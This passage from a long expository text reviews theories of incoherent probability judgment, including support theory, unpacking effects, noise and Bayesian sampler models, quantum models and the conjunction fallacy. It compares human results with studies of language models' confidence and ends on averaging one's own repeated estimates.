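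The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit all four majors, than when it was physics or French literature, which suit none of them especially well. Probability theory has no room for this, since evidence that favours every option equally should favour none. To explain it, Koehler and colleagues proposed that people neglect the alternatives more when the option in front of them looks strong. They multiply the support for the alternatives by

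w = 1 − b × s(option being judged)

where b is a positive constant. If b is 0.2 and each of four majors has a support of 1, w is 0.8 and the probabilities sum to 1.18. If a new piece of evidence doubles the support for all four, w falls to 0.6 and the sum rises to 1.43.

### Why the parts outweigh the whole

Unpacking might work through memory, by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. A doctor who had not thought of appendicitis has good reason to change her answer when she sees it on the list. But the physicians who judged the heart attack patient can hardly have forgotten that he might live between one and ten years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute that result to attention, because mentioning a possibility makes it more salient and it then seems more likely.

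In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to distinguish between naming the parts in one question and asking about each part separately. The original theory set the support for a list equal to the sum of the support for its parts. The revised version, which Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, use as their starting point, allows the list to have less:

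s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In the example about deaths, the list of natural causes might have a support of 4 instead of 4.5, which would make the judged probability 0.67. Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested two reasons for the second inequality. People who read "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may notice that this covers every homicide and judge the category as a whole, which undoes the unpacking. They may also start from the probability of one part and add too little for the others.

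A different kind of anchoring could produce some of the same results even if support played no role. People may start by giving every option on a list an equal share, which would be 33% for the three options on the doctors' short list and 17% for the six on the long one. The doctors' estimates for gastroenteritis, 31% and 16%, are close to these figures. Ectopic pregnancy fits less well, since it got 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, judging from the remaining percentages.

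People who judge a single outcome may similarly start from 50%, because it will either happen or not. Pulling four probabilities towards 50% moves their total from 100% towards 200%, while two complementary probabilities still sum to 100%. *Surprisingly Rational*, by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, derives the same two patterns from random noise alone. The totals of 164% and 99% are therefore consistent with support theory, but also with these two other explanations.

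### When more detail lowers the probability

Unpacking an event's description sometimes lowers its judged probability, which support theory rules out. In a 1999 study, students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but the longer one names two unusual causes.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested the role of typical examples with 162 British and American students. One item described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. In place of "some types of pets", some students read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" and others read "horses or some other types of pets". Two further groups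 memorised a list of words that included the example, then answered the packed question, which named no example. The table gives the average probability over all the items.

| Version of the question | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Packed | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| Untypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| Typical example memorised beforehand | 55.1% |
| Untypical example memorised beforehand | 55.0% |

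Naming tarantulas made almost no difference, and naming horses lowered the probability by nearly 12 points. Memorising either example had no effect, which counts against the idea that unpacking works only by bringing more possibilities to mind. The researchers proposed that people already think of typical cases when they read a category's name, so a typical example adds nothing, while an untypical one draws attention to an unlikely case. With only seven usable items, the result might have depended on the choice of examples, but Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern. They concluded that support theory, which Rottenstreich had helped revise, could not account for their findings as it stood.

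Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They argue that a longer description takes more effort to process, and that people treat this effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

Much of this conflict disappears once we separate the two inequalities in the revised theory. The experiments on natural deaths, the actress, the heart attack patient and college majors all asked for a separate number for each part, whereas the students who read about Sarah gave one number for the whole list. The evidence that separate judgments add up to too much is strong, but the evidence that listing the parts within one question raises the answer is much weaker. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Tversky themselves predicted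 the second effect three times and found it twice.

In the clearest case among the medical experiments, 32% of medical students recommended a brain scan for a woman with lupus, fever and a headache when the question listed five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis. But three of the added diagnoses were inflammation or infection inside the skull, and another was bleeding there, so a student could reasonably take the longer list as a hint from someone who knew more about the case.

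The prediction for two possibilities also has exceptions. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found in 1999 that the judged probabilities of two complementary hypotheses can sum to less than 1, which is called superadditivity. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (2001), Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1.

### How researchers amended the theory

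Idson and colleagues changed the equation to allow for people treating the hypothesis in the question differently from its alternative. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two hypotheses each have a support of 1, and a person multiplies the support for whichever one the question doesn't mention by 1.5. Each hypothesis then gets a judged probability of 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the two sum to 0.80. With a multiplier of 0.75, each gets 0.57 and they sum to 1.14. The revised equation predicted people's judgments better than the original, but it no longer implies the theory's boldest prediction, that two complementary judgments always sum to 1.

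To explain why unpacking sometimes lowers a probability, Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the parts instead of adding it. In another experiment, participants read about Linda, a single, outspoken and socially conscious woman. They found "Linda is a journalist" better supported than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second is true whenever the first is. If "journalist" has a support of 6 and "realtor" has a support of 1, adding gives 7 for the pair, but averaging gives 3.5. People may average when they judge how well a description fits a person, and add when they think about frequencies. Asking about a randomly chosen American instead of Linda removed the effect, which supports this distinction.

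Brenner and Koehler give each alternative its own weight. Someone judging whether a popular incumbent will lose an election may think about a recent scandal and hardly consider the three challengers one by one. Someone judging whether the weakest challenger will lose is more likely to think of each stronger rival. In four experiments, a model with separate weights accounted for nearly all the variation in people's judgments. The separate weights make the theory more accurate but harder to refute, because more patterns of judgment fit it.

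### Rival answers that a model finds certain

Language models can violate additivity far more severely than the physicians did. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) had models produce several answers to a question, then asked about each answer in a separate prompt. One question was how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït had served as Mufti of Tunisia (the correct answer is three). GPT-4.1 gave 100% confidence for eight of the ten answers from one to ten years, and 80% for the other two. After a small correction for overlap between answers, the total was 956%.

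In support theory, 100% confidence in "seven years" means that all other numbers of years together have no support. But when the next prompt asked about eight years, "seven years" became one of those unsupported alternatives.

For a question about what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case, the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, totaled 5.91 across the possible answers. It rated a gun, a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickles each as almost certain. This example is less clear-cut because a cello case can hold more than one thing. But across 1,000 trivia questions, totals above 1 were common, and totals tended to be higher when the model's main answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 showed the same tendency on a harder set of questions.

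Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility. When a model has little information about a topic, the appearance of a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. They note that this may not be strictly irrational, because the claim is itself information and differs between prompts. This is the conversational explanation again, and the test that counted against it in people would also be informative for models. A model's confidence in "he survived" and its confidence in "he died" should sum to more than 1 if suggestibility is the cause, but to about 1 if the cause is neglect of packed alternatives, as support theory proposes.

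Existing evidence suggests that models' confidence often fails to be additive even with two possibilities. The bias towards "yes" or "no" that Huang measured in moral judgments has this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's chances of saying yes to "Do you approve?" and yes to "Do you oppose?" summed to only 0.09, while GPT-5.6 Luna's, when it answered with letters, summed to 1.42. These are chances of giving an answer, not stated probabilities, but they show that a general bias for or against whatever the prompt proposes can make confidence non-additive without any unpacking.

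To correct the excess, Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that a model has a coherent hidden confidence and that its reports on rival answers all exaggerate it by the same factor. Dividing each report by the total then recovers the hidden value:

corrected confidence = reported confidence / total over all rival answers

If the total is less than 1, the reported confidence doesn't change. The model's confidence that the cello case held a gun falls from 1.00 to 1.00/5.91, or 0.17. The full method, called DiNCo, averages this figure with the share of sampled replies that give the same answer. The table shows the calibration error (lower is better) for three models.

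| Model | Uncorrected | Divided by total | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 (harder questions) | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |

Division alone helped two of the models and hurt the third, so the total carries information about error, but the assumption of a constant factor holds only roughly. The result also depends on which alternatives are listed. If a bomb were the only alternative, the model's confidence in a gun would be 0.50. Dividing by the total makes the numbers coherent, but it can't show that the model had a coherent underlying belief.

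Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoided putting all the answers in one prompt and asking the model to divide 100% between them, because a model can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the incoherence. A longer list of diagnoses halved the probability the Stanford doctors gave to gastroenteritis, even though their answers also had to add up to 100%.

### Unpacking and paraphrase

Unpacking differs from paraphrasing because it names possibilities that the shorter description leaves out. If the Democratic candidate is also the incumbent, "the Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent wins" describe the same outcome, but neither lists the parts of the other. Brenner and Koehler use this pair to show that one event can have several descriptions. Support theory allows these descriptions to have different support, since one brings the party to mind and the other the advantages of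 office. But it does not predict which will seem more probable, so either result would fit the theory. Replacing "How likely is it?" with "What is the probability?" changes the wording of the question but not the description of the event.

Opposite probability words raise a separate problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn words such as "likely" into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the average answers with pooled results from 20 studies of people. The table gives the sum for each pair of opposites.

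| Pair of words | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

Petridis and colleagues call sums below 100 subadditivity and compare them with unpacking, although the usual term would be superadditivity. Such sums need not be incoherent, because English does not require "unlikely" to be as far below 50% as "likely" is above it, and no event here has been divided into parts. The sums matter when a researcher converts words into credences. A model that calls rain likely and no rain unlikely is consistent, but converting its two answers with the human averages would give probabilities that sum to 0.85.

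Support theory can therefore explain only some of the changes in a model's confidence. If a prompt lists rival diagnoses and the model becomes less sure of its first one, the rivals may have gained support, as they did for the doctors. This explanation doesn't apply to the shifts that Matta and colleagues found when they paraphrased factual questions, because the paraphrases gave the model no new possibilities to consider.

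## Can noisy sampling explain incoherent probability judgments?

Support theory attributes incoherence to how people weigh evidence. According to a rival family of theories, people's underlying probabilities are coherent, and errors arise when people consult them. For example, a woman estimating the chance of rain on a random day in Dublin recalls or imagines some days and counts the wet ones instead of looking up a number in her head, much as survey respondents draw on whichever considerations come to mind. If she thinks of only a few days, or misremembers some, her answer will change from one occasion to the next. It may also be wrong on average, in a predictable direction.

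### Probability theory plus noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts worked out a simple version of this idea in *Surprisingly Rational*. A person's memory holds many past episodes, each with a marker that reads 1 if event A happened and 0 if it didn't. To judge the probability of A, the person counts the 1s and divides by the number of episodes, but misreads each marker with a small probability d. If A happened in a share P of the episodes, the person correctly reads a 1 in 1 − d of those and wrongly reads a 1 in d of the rest:

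mean report = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

If d is 0.1, people will on average give 10% to an event that has never happened and 90% to one that always has. The errors cancel only at 50%, because a rare event has more 0s to misread than 1s, and a common event has more 1s. The formula therefore reproduces conservatism, people's well-documented tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

Support theory was designed to explain two patterns, and noisy sampling also produces both. The reports for an event and its opposite sum, on average, to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. But when someone judges n parts of an event separately, each report adds its own d, so the reports for the parts sum to (n − 1)d more, on average, than the report for the whole.

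To explain the findings on unpacking, the theory needs different amounts of noise in different studies. Estimates for the three natural causes of death added up to 15 percentage points more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole, which implies a d of 0.075. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164%, which implies a d of 0.32. The theory doesn't explain why the physicians would misread memories about four times as often, though noise may well differ between people and tasks.

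### Where the noise cancels

The theory's most distinctive prediction concerns combinations of judgments. For any two events, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Replacing each probability with its mean report gives

(1 − 2d) × [P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)] + d + d − d − d = 0

The bracket is already zero, and the four noise terms cancel. In other combinations, some noise remains. For example, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero, since A happens either with B or without it, but adding two estimates and subtracting one leaves one d.

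Costello and Watts tested this with judgments about Irish weather, such as the probability that a random day is cold, or cold and cloudy. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, and the combination in which noise should cancel averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In the second, 66 students judged nine pairs:

| Combination | Prediction | Average (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
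| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.4 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.5 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 26.5 |
| P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B) | d | 26.2 |

The last four averages are close together, as they should be if each measures the same d. Two further combinations, which should equal 2d, averaged 48.7 and 52.7, but they add little evidence because each is algebraically the sum of two rows in the table. Costello and Watts also pool the first two rows to get an average of −0.01, but this makes the fit look better than it is because a negative deviation offsets a positive one.

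At least one mental shortcut could produce such cancellation, although they argue that none could, because a shortcut has no access to the rules of probability. Suppose people judge both "A and B" and "A or B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B. If A has a probability of 0.2 and B of 0.6, both compounds get 0.4, and 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 is zero. The last four rows of the table are better evidence against this shortcut, because it predicts averages of 50 for them and the observed averages are about 25.

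### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the pull towards the middle without any misreading. Suppose a man at a village fair has thrown one ball at a coconut and knocked it off its stick. If he took this single sample at face value, he would expect every throw to succeed. It makes more sense to hedge, and the model does so with a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any evidence comes in. The prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, which favours neither success nor failure. With β = 1, it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After S successes in N samples, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of

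estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

It is as if he had seen β extra successes and β extra failures. With β = 1, his estimate after one successful throw is 2/3. Over many occasions, S averages N × P, so

mean report = (N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

For an event with a probability of 0.20, eight samples and β = 1 give a mean report of (1.6 + 1)/10 = 0.26. The noise model with d = 0.1 gives 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.1, which is also 0.26. The two formulas agree for every P whenever d = β/(N + 2β), so average judgments of simple events, "and" statements and "or" statements can't distinguish the models.

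The distortion is a malfunction in the noise model, but in the Bayesian sampler it improves accuracy. If all probabilities are equally common, a single sample taken at face value has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.41, and hedging toward 0.5 reduces this to 0.24. However, the hedged estimates are incoherent. Zhu and colleagues consider this a small loss, because someone who draws fresh samples for every question will rarely give coherent answers even without hedging.

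The size of the effect is harder to explain. A d of 0.25, as in the weather experiment, corresponds to N = 2β, or two samples if β is 1. But Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in British texts. That would mean about half a sample per judgment, so the students either used a stronger prior or had some other reason to keep their estimates near the middle.

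### Evidence that separates the two models

The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of thunder given lightning. Suppose lightning occurs on 10% of days and thunder on exactly the same days. In the Bayesian sampler, a person thinks of eight days with lightning, finds thunder on all of them, and reports (8 + 1)/10 = 0.90. Costello and Watts's original model covers only unconditional probabilities, but one can extend it by letting noise affect which days a person picks. With d = 0.1, the person correctly picks 90% of the lightning days, or 9% of all days, and wrongly picks 10% of the others, also 9% of all days. Half of the chosen days therefore had no lightning. The person reads "thunder" on 90% of the chosen days that had lightning and 10% of those that didn't, so the mean report is 0.50. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler predicted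 people's average judgments better.

Variability offers another test. In the noise model, the variance of repeated reports is d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of episodes in memory, so it is the same for every event. In the Bayesian sampler, it is

variance = N × P(1 − P) / (N + 2β)²

which peaks at P = 0.5. With eight samples and β = 1, the standard deviation is 0.14 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.06 for one with a probability of 0.05. People's repeated judgments do vary most near 50%, according to Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The noise model predicts constant variance only because the person consults the same memories each time, and drawing a random handful would again make judgments near 50% the most variable. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which model best fitted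 the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples they assumed.

Both models treat samples as independent, but one remembered or imagined case tends to lead to a similar one. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) includes this dependence and applies the resulting model to estimates, choices, confidence intervals and response times as well as probabilities. Correlated samples carry less information than independent ones. If neighbouring samples correlate at 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, eight samples are about as informative as three independent ones.

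When each sample depends on the last, the starting point also affects the judgment. The 2020 paper uses this to explain why naming an atypical example lowers an event's judged probability. Someone who reads "horses or some other types of pets" starts searching among pets that Sarah is unlikely to hate, and finds few that she would hate. An earlier answer could affect a later one in the same way. *The samplr package*, which describes software for such models, includes cases where a choice pulls a later estimate towards it or pushes it away, as in the assimilation and contrast effects found in surveys.

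### The conjunction fallacy

The hardest test for these theories is the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 experiments, people read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and taken part in anti-nuclear protests, and ranked statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

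Noise can produce this error because the two reports vary, so the one for "A and B" sometimes comes out higher than the one for A. With a d of 0.25 and 100 memories, the values Costello and Watts used in simulations, this happens about a third of the time if the true probability of "A and B" is 5 points below that of A, and about 5% of the time if it is 20 points below. The error should therefore be most common when A is unlikely and B is likely, because the probabilities of A and "A and B" are then close. Experiments have found this pattern.

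However, the noise model can't produce a conjunction fallacy rate above 50%. If noise affects both judgments equally, the average report for "A and B" is never higher than the average for A, so people shouldn't rate "A and B" as more likely than A more often than they do the reverse. Costello and Watts reply that the 80% rate in the Linda problem is inflated. For example, some people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist". Experiments that use bets or spell out the alternatives find rates between 10% and 50%, and questions about frequencies usually give 20% to 40%. Costello and Watts's own weather experiments found 49% and 46%.

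The reply leaves some difficulties. Tversky and Kahneman first gave the two statements about Linda to separate groups, and the feminist bank teller got the higher average ranking, which equal noise doesn't predict. Costello and Watts also quote someone who knew that betting on the single event was always right but still felt drawn to the conjunction, which sounds more like a consistent bias than random error.

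Students with noisier judgments committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But each student's noise was estimated from combinations such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). Rating "A and B" too highly raises that total and also leads to more fallacies, so part of the correlation results from how noise was measured. Measuring noise from repeated answers to the same question would be a fairer test.

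Later versions of the noise model allow conjunction fallacy rates above 50% by making compound events noisier, and the Bayesian sampler does so by assuming that people draw fewer samples for them. Suppose A has a probability of 0.05 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.04. If the noise rate d is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for the conjunction, the mean reports are 0.14 and 0.22. With 100 memories, about 95% of people would commit the fallacy. The Bayesian sampler gives the same averages if people draw eight samples for A and three for the conjunction.

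The amendment has a cost, because it spoils the cancellation that was the theory's best evidence. If d′ is the noise for compound events, then on average

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 2(d′ − d) × [P(A) + P(B) − 1]

where the left side uses people's reports and the right side uses the true probabilities. Two events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 should give −0.10 with the same noise levels, while two very common events should give a positive value. The weather experiments mixed common and rare events, so these deviations could largely cancel in the overall average. Breaking the results down by pair would show whether they are there.

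### The quantum rival

In the quantum model, a belief is an arrow, and answering a question moves the arrow onto the axis for that answer. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues applied this to Linda in 2011 by assuming that people consider the likelier event first. Suppose the axis for "feminist" lies 20 degrees from the arrow and the axis for "bank teller" lies 80 degrees from it, on the same side. The probability of "bank teller" alone is cos²80°, or 0.03. The probability of "feminist" is cos²20°, or 0.88. The arrow then moves to the feminist axis, which is 60 degrees from the "bank teller" axis, so the probability of "bank teller" becomes cos²60°, or 0.25. Multiplying 0.88 by 0.25 gives a probability of 0.22 for "feminist" followed by "bank teller", far above the 0.03 for "bank teller" alone. Intuitively, once people picture Linda as a feminist, they find it easier to imagine her working in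 a bank.

Since the product can never exceed the probability of the first event, this model rules out double fallacies, in which "A and B" seems more likely than either A or B alone, but people do commit them. Just before the 2020 American election, 1,451 people each made 78 judgments about Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) examined 553 of these people. Their judgments contained a conjunction fallacy 58.5% of the time, and 37% of these fallacies were double fallacies.

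Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, who collected the data, therefore added sampling and response noise to the quantum model in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (2025). Their version allows double fallacies and predicted people's judgments better than the Bayesian sampler did. But it is more flexible than the original and gives up the prediction that made the original easy to refute.

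The same data are a problem for both classical models. For any two states, the probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners should sum to 100%. A pull towards 50% can raise the average total to 200% at most. People's totals missed 100% by an average of 125 points, which suggests typical totals of around 225%, and noise and hedging can't easily explain totals that high, however few samples people draw.

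When A causes B, the quantum model predicts that "A and B" may seem more likely than B but not more likely than A. Experiments have instead found both errors equally often, as the noise model predicts. The conjunction fallacy alone can't show which model is right. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that a classical model can also produce it if answering one question can change how a person answers the next.

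### The same tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths tested similar identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, using 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and technology. The models' answers followed the human pattern. Combinations with equal numbers of plus and minus signs came out near zero, those with one extra plus sign higher, and those with two higher still. When the researchers repeated each question five times, the answers varied most near 0.5. Larger models deviated less.

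Processes other than noisy sampling could also produce this resemblance. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a respondent who answered 0.5 to everything would deviate from the identities in the same way. Any respondent whose answers shrink towards 0.5 would too, whether because of misreading, hedging or a habit of writing "0.5" when unsure.

Later models have departed from the pattern in different ways. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the election questions, asked it to answer as each of the 553 people, and showed it only its last seven answers. It committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of judgments, and almost none were double fallacies. Its probabilities for Biden and Trump winning a state summed to almost exactly 1, as did its probabilities for the four combinations of winners in two states. GPT-5's training data may have included the 2020 results, but the fallacy rate was even lower,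 at 12.9%, for questions about the 2028 election.

Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian sampler fits these results. In both, the four combinations should sum to 1 + 2d, so GPT-5's totals imply a d of less than 0.001. With so little distortion, fallacies should be very rare, but GPT-5 committed them in nearly one in five judgments.

Imannezhad and colleagues see a closer match with the early quantum model, partly because GPT-5's rates of conjunction and disjunction fallacies correlated at 0.97 across the simulated people. (The disjunction fallacy is judging "A or B" less probable than A.) The correlation in real people was 0.03. They warn that the 0.97 correlation could reflect how rare GPT-5's fallacies were.

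The high correlation between conjunction and disjunction fallacies may have a simpler explanation than quantum probability. Suppose GPT-5 gives 30% to "Biden wins Ohio" and 32% to "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan". If its probabilities for opposite outcomes add up to 100%, it will give 70% to "Trump wins Ohio" and 68% to "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan". Every conjunction fallacy would then come with a disjunction fallacy, so the two would be highly correlated. The conjunction fallacies themselves could arise if GPT-5's estimate for a state drifted after its earlier answer was no longer in its context.

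Other models fail the test that GPT-5 passed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. If the noise is symmetric, the two probabilities should sum to 1 on average. The table shows the results for Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and for the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Source of probability | Average total | Average distance of the total from 1 |
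|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, verbalized confidence | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Jev's totals were about five times further from 1 than its variation between identical requests could explain. Measured by token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. These results look more like a bias towards "yes" or "no" than noise around a coherent probability. Huang also found such a bias in models' moral judgments. Jev did resemble people in that its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to more than 1, at 1.14. But neither Jev nor Qwen gave a higher probability that a label did not apply when the question listed the other two labels.

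The conjunction fallacy has become uncommon in strong models. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violation rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Yet when a probability should have consistently risen or fallen with a dose, all five gave answers in the wrong order about 30% of the time, so avoiding the fallacy doesn't make a model coherent in general. Success on one version of a problem doesn't always carry over to a new version either. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Jev was right in all 500 responses to a classic conjunction task and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited one.

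In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote new character sketches in the style of Linda's. For one sketch, of a keen birdwatcher, models judged how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one version of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated such conjunctions below their less likely part on average, as they should. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse when they judged each statement in a separate prompt instead of judging them all together, rating conjunctions 2 to 3 points higher relative to the less likely part. Separate prompts allow answers to vary independently and also hide the logical relation between the statements, so the difference doesn't show which of these matters.

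### Does a similar pattern mean a similar mechanism?

Zhu and Griffiths suggest why language models might behave like Bayesian samplers. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to averaging over possible hidden causes of the text, each weighted by how plausible the text makes it. If the hidden cause is the probability of an event, the model's answer is an estimate that combines evidence with a prior. The argument assumes that the order of items in the text carries no information and that the probability a model states matches the one it infers. Zhu and Griffiths offer it as a conjecture, and their data don't distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the noise model.

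For the Bayesian sampler to explain incoherent judgments, matching the pattern of errors is not enough. Bias and variability must both come from having few samples, so more samples should reduce both. In a language model, however, bias can remain when there is little variability. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers should hardly vary. Under the Bayesian sampler, that would imply a huge number of samples, and the bias should vanish too. But a model that writes "0.5" to every question at temperature 0 is incoherent even though its answers never vary.

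Evidence from recent models also suggests a different cause. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

The models' coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Some of the incoherence remained after accounting for the effects of rewording, and this remainder was specific to particular questions. It was unrelated to how long the models reasoned. If reasoning worked like drawing more samples, longer reasoning should have reduced it.

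The models' persistent incoherence was also a sign of error, as incoherence is in people. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* finds that people with more coherent judgments tend to be more accurate. It also shows that the Bayesian sampler can reproduce this pattern, because drawing more samples improves both coherence and accuracy. In the models, gaps or conflicts in what they have learned about a topic could reduce both without any sampling.

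The cause of incoherence matters when recovering a credence from incoherent reports. If the noise model is right about a person whose d is 0.1, an average report of 0.26 implies a credence of (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.20, and the same correction works for all of that person's judgments. If the incoherence differs from question to question, no single correction works. An observer would need to know the error on each question, which the reports alone don't reveal.

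## What is gained by averaging one's own repeated estimates?

The Bayesian sampler assumes that an estimate rests on a few samples. If so, a second attempt draws new samples, and the average of the two answers should tend to be closer to the truth. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States (about 30% at the time). They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each question, which 255 people gave immediately and 173 gave three weeks later.

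Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, registered their plan in advance and then repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian students. The table shows the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between guess and truth.

| Study and timing of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
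| Original, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess every time. Second guesses were worse than first ones, so people had not looked up the answers in between. The gain is small, though, with the typical error in the first row falling from 23.6 percentage points to 22.5. Vul and Pashler estimated that a person's second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess when made immediately, and about a third as much when made three weeks later.

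It is less clear how much waiting helps. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) list the replication by Steegen and colleagues among the studies that confirmed a benefit of delay, but Steegen and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Averaging improved on their students' first guesses equally with and without the delay, but it improved on the second guesses more after the delay. The two groups also differed from the start, since the delayed group answered online instead of in a laboratory and made more accurate first guesses.

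Comparing the average with both guesses together gives a more consistent picture. For any two guesses,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the two guesses − (gap between them)² / 4

By this measure, the gain was larger after the three-week delay in both studies, at 129 compared with 89 in the original and 86 compared with 61 in the replication. People's two guesses were therefore further apart after the delay. But the equation guarantees some gain whenever two guesses differ. Comparing the average with the first guess is more informative, because a person has that guess anyway.

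### The error of an average

Suppose that guesses miss the truth by b on average, that they vary around this with a standard deviation of σ, and that any two of them correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum of n guesses contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, and adding the squared bias gives

mean squared error = b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

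For one person's guesses, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the person's lasting error, such as a habit of guessing high. If different people guess independently, ρ is zero. The table uses b = 6 and σ = 8.

| Number of guesses | One person (ρ = 0.5) | Different people (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 68 |
| 5 | 74 | 49 |
| 10 | 71 | 42 |
| No limit | 68 | 36 |

However many guesses this person averages, the error never falls below 68, the same error two independent people reach by averaging one guess each. In general, averaging two guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging single guesses from 2/(1 + ρ) independent people, and averaging an unlimited number is as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1/ρ people.

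Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured these limits outside the laboratory. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects filled a large container, with €100,000 for the closest guess. Visitors made 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. The researchers analyzed the logarithms of the guesses because the raw guesses were so skewed that their average was at least 346% too high.

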